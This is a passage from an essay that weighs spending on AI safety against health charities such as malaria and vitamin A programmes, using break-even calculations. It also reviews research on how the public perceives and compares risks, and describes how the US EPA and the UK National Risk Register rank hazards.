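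Governments rarely move the money from a cancelled programme straight to a better one. *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow To The Best*, an essay about the American AIDS programme PEPFAR, points out that the $6 billion a year saved by cancelling it would go into some $1,500 billion of other federal spending. The essay estimates that PEPFAR saves about 250,000 lives a year and that the money would do about 100 times less good there. The factor of 100 is a guess, borrowed from a comparison of charities. Still, someone who thinks AI safety matters more than AIDS has no reason to welcome the closure of an AIDS programme unless the money would go to AI safety.

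### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) recommends four programmes and estimates what each spent per life saved:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Payments to parents who have infants vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 |

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. If AI safety work is to match that by preventing extinction, each billion dollars must lower the chance of extinction by:

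*200,000 / 8.2 billion = 0.0024 percentage points*

This is about one chance in 41,000. How hard it would be to achieve depends partly on the size of the initial risk.

| Chance of extinction | Part of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger gave a higher figure) | One part in 4,100 |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022 tournament) | One part in 1,230 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022 tournament) | One part in 156 |
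| 0.01% | About a quarter |
| 0.001% | Impossible, since removing all of it is not enough |

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 1,000 researchers for four years. On the AI experts' estimate, those researchers would have to remove less than a thousandth of the risk. Nobody has measured how much any amount of safety research lowers the risk, so we don't know whether they could do that.

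Charles Jones's model implies a much less favourable answer. He assumed that spending a year's American GDP would lower a 1 per cent risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, the first billion dollars would lower it by only 0.000012 points, a two-hundredth of what the comparison requires. It would save about 1,000 expected lives worldwide, at $1 million each. That is well below the $10 million or so at which American agencies value a life, but mosquito nets save lives for far less. If the government counted only American lives, the cost would be about $25 million per life, which is more than the agencies' figure.

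Asteroid defence did better. Judith Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance of a devastating impact by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. If such an impact would kill everyone, the cost was about $30,000 per expected life saved, six times what it costs to save a life through GiveWell's charities. So preventing a rare catastrophe can come fairly close to the best health charities in cost-effectiveness when people know how to do it. AI researchers don't agree on a task equivalent to astronomers' search for asteroids.

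Other assumptions would raise or lower the break-even. If an extra billion dollars did only half as much good as GiveWell's past grants, the required reduction in risk would fall to 0.0012 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise it to about 0.004 points, because a young child saved from malaria gains perhaps 60 years and the average victim of extinction would lose about 36. These changes matter much less than how far the safety work would reduce the risk, which is unknown.

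### Would short timelines make other work pointless?

Some people who expect superintelligence within a few years think it will make work on most other causes pointless. They may believe that a safe superintelligence will solve the remaining problems, or that a dangerous one will kill everyone charities have saved. Others argue that the world will soon change so much that donors should save their money for later.

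The optimistic version leaves out the people who die in the meantime. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so even if AI eliminated it five years from now, about 3 million would die first. Children who survived until then would also benefit from whatever else AI brought. If AI extended lives by centuries, as Nick Bostrom imagines, handing out mosquito nets today would be worth far more, because the children they saved could live that much longer.

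A superintelligence might also be unable to remove the political obstacles to treatment. Scientists have already invented drugs that keep people with HIV alive, but South Africa's government held them back and the American government later cut the aid that paid for them. An AI could invent better drugs without changing either kind of decision.

The pessimistic version is weaker than it sounds unless doom is nearly certain. Suppose that a child whom a charity saves would otherwise live another 60 years, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone at some point in the next ten. If it does, the child gets about five more years on average. The expected gain is then:

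*0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 years*

That is only 9 per cent less than before. Even at Geoffrey Irving's figure of 50 per cent, the child gains 32.5 years, and the charity pays slightly less than twice as much for each year of life.

Waiting makes more sense for slow projects. A 20-year plan for a country's hospitals may be out of date long before it is complete, while malaria medicine works in the season it is given. Uncertainty about the future also affects AI safety research, which may not apply to later systems. But a charity that suspends its work until things are clearer will lose its staff to other jobs.

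Someone can accept all these replies and still think the next dollar should go to AI safety, because malaria work might keep nearly all its value and still do less good per dollar. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle which does more good per dollar, but the break-even calculation addresses that question.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

Few people prioritize dangers by deaths prevented per dollar, and most don't rank them by deaths alone. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to give the least risky item on a list a score of 10 and to score the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Experts' scores closely followed the annual deaths from each item, while laypeople's scores followed them only moderately.

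In a larger study, Slovic's team asked people about some 90 activities and technologies. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that people thought dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They thought microwave ovens might do delayed and little-known damage, but saw the risk as voluntary and unlikely to be catastrophic. Nuclear power rated badly on nearly every measure. People dreaded it and saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bore the risk. Cars kill far more people each year but raised few of these concerns.

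James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis applied similar ideas to AI in September 2026. He told Broad and Metz that AI causes so much concern because it is "not understood and not under our perceived control".

People disagree about whether such reactions are mistakes. In *Risk*, a guide to these controversies for the US National Research Council, Fischhoff suggests that people may disagree more about what "risk" means than about how large a given risk is. If a factory's neighbours object that they never agreed to breathe its fumes, a table of death rates, which they may already know, doesn't answer their objection.

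One way to separate values from biases is to ask whether people would still want a feature of a risk to count once they knew the numbers. Consent probably passes this test, since most people think it worse to impose a danger on someone than to let them choose it. Catastrophic potential may also pass, because a thousand deaths in one town can destroy the town, while the same number spread across a country leaves relatives and neighbours to look after the survivors. Fear of flying fails, because someone who drives instead in order to stay alive has made a mistake by their own standard, since driving the same distance is more likely to kill them.

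Unfamiliarity is harder to classify. It is a poor reason to worry about most new gadgets, and leaded petrol was harmful despite being familiar. But when nobody understands a technology, the range of possible death tolls is wide, and the high end of that range raises the expected number of deaths. This makes it reasonable to worry about AI, though its newness alone does not. Lack of control is partly a factual matter. Companies can still shut down a system that misbehaves, but people disagree about whether they will remain able to.

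Experts on AI don't rank its dangers by size alone either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks and asked each to choose the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8 per cent picked it. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among these choices but only 20th by severity. Part of the difference may come from the method, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top three from the whole list.

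Experts can also have habits of thought that outsiders lack. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, encountered the early movement against AI risk at Oxford. He complained to Broad and Metz that too many of its thinkers fit every event into a story they have told for more than a decade. This habit may explain why they notice some dangers and overlook others, but their story could still be true.

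### Which risk comparisons do people accept?

Chemical companies faced the problem of comparing risks long before AI companies did. In 1988 their American trade association published *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for plant managers by Covello, Slovic and Sandman. The association had mainly wanted tables of comparative risks, and Peter Sandman later recalled that he and his co-authors wrote the rest of the manual to soften the tables.

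One of its chapters, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, sorts comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable the public should find them:

| Rank | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk before and after the plant installed filters |
| 2 | The risk with and without new equipment |
| 3 | The risk on an average day and on the worst day |
| 4 | The risk and the cost of reducing it |
| 5 | The plant's emissions and an unrelated danger, such as driving |

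The chapter warns managers not to tell people at a public meeting that driving there was riskier than the emissions, because the audience would take this to mean that people who drive have lost the right to object to pollution. It also advises against telling mothers that the emissions are less dangerous than the peanut butter they feed their children. By this ranking, comparing AI with car crashes or leaded petrol belongs in the last group, and comparing the risk from AI with and without a year's delay belongs in the second.

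The manual's ranking came from its writers' experience, and it failed its first test. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to rate how acceptable the manual's 14 example statements were. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's predictions. People even rated comparisons of unrelated risks as fairly acceptable.

Slovic and Covello, who co-wrote the manual, suggested that the setting had been too friendly, because participants imagined advising a plant manager in a calm community. *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (Johnson, 2003) therefore repeated the study with more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a hostile setting. The predictions failed in both settings, and more than half of all ratings were positive. Participants' preferences also varied too much for any single ranking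 to suit them all. Sandman has since conceded that research hasn't confirmed all of what he calls the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he still thinks the worst comparisons fail, especially with angry audiences.

The purpose of a comparison may matter more than its type. In the study by Roth and colleagues, the statement about unrelated risks included a note that it was meant only to give a sense of size. *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, a reply by Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), describes a mock trial in which the comparison was meant to do more than convey size. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in a case against a company for exposing a school's pupils and staff to its asbestos. All the jurors learned that three years at the school would kill an estimated 0.23 pupils per million.

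Some also saw a table with much higher figures for other risks, such as 170 per million for a daily diet drink and 11 for peanut butter. An expert for the company told them he would happily send his own family to the school. A third group saw the same table and then read a reply from an expert for the school. She said accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, particularly if the smaller one brings no benefit and children have no choice about it.

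| What jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos figure only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

People found the comparisons reassuring only until someone challenged them. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and the trial was artificial. But the result suggests that telling people to accept AI because it is safer than driving will convince them only until an opponent points out that they choose to drive.

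### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harm?

People who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe may still object to talking about it so much. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. Like Jack Stilgoe's complaint, this argument works only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

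*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant either saw no headlines or read five about one subject: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep their tone consistent.

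Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows the average change in these ratings among people who read about existential risks, compared with those who read nothing.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
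| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

(An asterisk marks a result that could easily be chance, or in the case of −0.42 only just could be, once one allows for the number of hypotheses tested.)

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, without consistently making them care less about immediate harm. Whichever headlines they had read, people in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not recur in the third, a larger study that used the same question.

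The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that frightening stories make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a parliament that spends a week on the risk of extinction has a week less for everything else. Participants had also read only five headlines before answering, rather than years of news coverage.

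*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by comparing how much time committees and regulators gave to present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which was released six months earlier.

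Another part of the complaint is that talk of extinction creates hype and so draws money into AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. But it accepts that such talk could distract people if it concerned only imaginary future systems and explicitly played down the harms of existing ones.

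Warnings about extinction may not hold people's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They think people avoid the subject of their own death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. If they are right, campaigners who want laws to prevent catastrophe might gain more support by starting with harms people already recognise.

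### Blame and the next dollar

A company can do wrong by imposing even a small risk without permission, and an enormous harm may be nobody's fault, so guilt and size are separate questions. The jurors in the asbestos trial treated them that way. Thirty of them first saw only the asbestos figure, then saw the comparisons and answered again. Twenty-one of the 30 lowered their estimate of the risk, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

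To judge a past decision, we need to know what the people in charge intended, what they could foresee and whether those at risk had agreed to it. Makers of leaded petrol such as the Ethyl Corporation had clear warnings and concealed what they were selling, so they deserve more blame than a company that causes the same number of deaths through an unforeseeable accident. But a child with lead in her blood needs the same treatment whether the poisoning was foreseeable or not. Similarly, malaria medicine saves lives for about $4,000 each, even though no company caused the disease.

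People who argue about AI often confuse how AI companies behave with how much priority AI safety deserves. Evidence that the companies are reckless doesn't make AI safety the world's first priority, because recklessness is little evidence of how many lives the next dollar would save. Nor do good motives mean that the danger needs no money, since a well-meaning company can still build something lethal, and preventing that may be cheap.

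Blame does affect some decisions about the future. Punishing a company that hides its test results may deter others, and an analyst can count the deaths this prevents like any others. Blame also affects who should pay. A government that enrolled patients on AIDS drugs and then withdrew them arguably owes those patients more than it owes strangers, even if the same money would save more strangers. This gives that government a reason to restore the drugs, but it doesn't give an independent donor a reason to choose those patients over others.

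Consent affects how people judge a government's actions afterwards, and it also limits what the government may do to save lives. Olle Häggström's demand that most of humanity agree before anyone builds superintelligence would still apply even if someone calculated that building it would do more good than harm. The demand doesn't help a donor choose between safety research and mosquito nets, since neither imposes a risk of extinction on anyone.

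### How governments rank risks

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a comparison of 31 environmental problems by its own managers and experts. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, harm to nature, and harm to property and other things people value. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, ranked near the top for cancer, although the agency was doing little about it. The agency put much more effort into hazardous waste sites, which ranked lower. Its priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' estimates of risk.

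The experts had deliberately left out how easily the agency could reduce each risk, what the reduction would cost and whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily. Their ranking therefore described only the harms that remained, which was not enough to justify moving money from waste sites to radon. The agency would also have needed evidence that a dollar spent on radon would prevent more cancers than a dollar spent on waste sites.

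The UK Government ranks the emergencies Britain may face in a public register, and published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains the method. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A pandemic from an unknown disease gets 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years.

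AI does not appear separately on this grid. The UK government classes it, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses these risks by a different method. AI still affects the main register indirectly, because officials have to show how chronic risks make emergencies worse. The guide's example is that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

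In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the government's risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government keeps every risk in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition refers to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. That label suits a gradual loss of skills better than the sudden disaster that Coxon and Hubinger fear.

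Putting loss of control on the main grid would make it easier to compare with a pandemic, but the comparison would still be rough. Officials judge malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so an attack can be 2.5 times as likely per year as an accident with the same likelihood score. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2 per cent, so a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-billion risk get the same score. The highest impact score has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed a million people in Britain and one that killed everyone would both get a 5.
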